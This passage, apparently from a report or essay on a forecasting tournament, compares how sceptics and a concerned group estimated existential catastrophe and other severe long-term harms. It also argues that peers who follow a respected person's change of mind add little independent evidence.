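The definition also made the disagreement look wider than it was. "Existential catastrophe" meant extinction or a collapse that left the human population tiny or extremely poor for at least a million years, so a permanent dictatorship in a populous and wealthy world would not count. The organisers also asked about a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, including extinction, a large fall in population and widespread misery. The median forecast was 30% among the sceptics and 40% among the concerned group. Many sceptics also considered their own low forecasts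 of existential catastrophe worryingly high, given the stakes.

One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. The organisers thought people would mostly treat such a change as a sign of new evidence, though some might follow their friends. Either way, if one respected person becomes more worried and ten colleagues follow, the eleven changes of mind should count as little more than one, unless the ten have examined the evidence for themselves.
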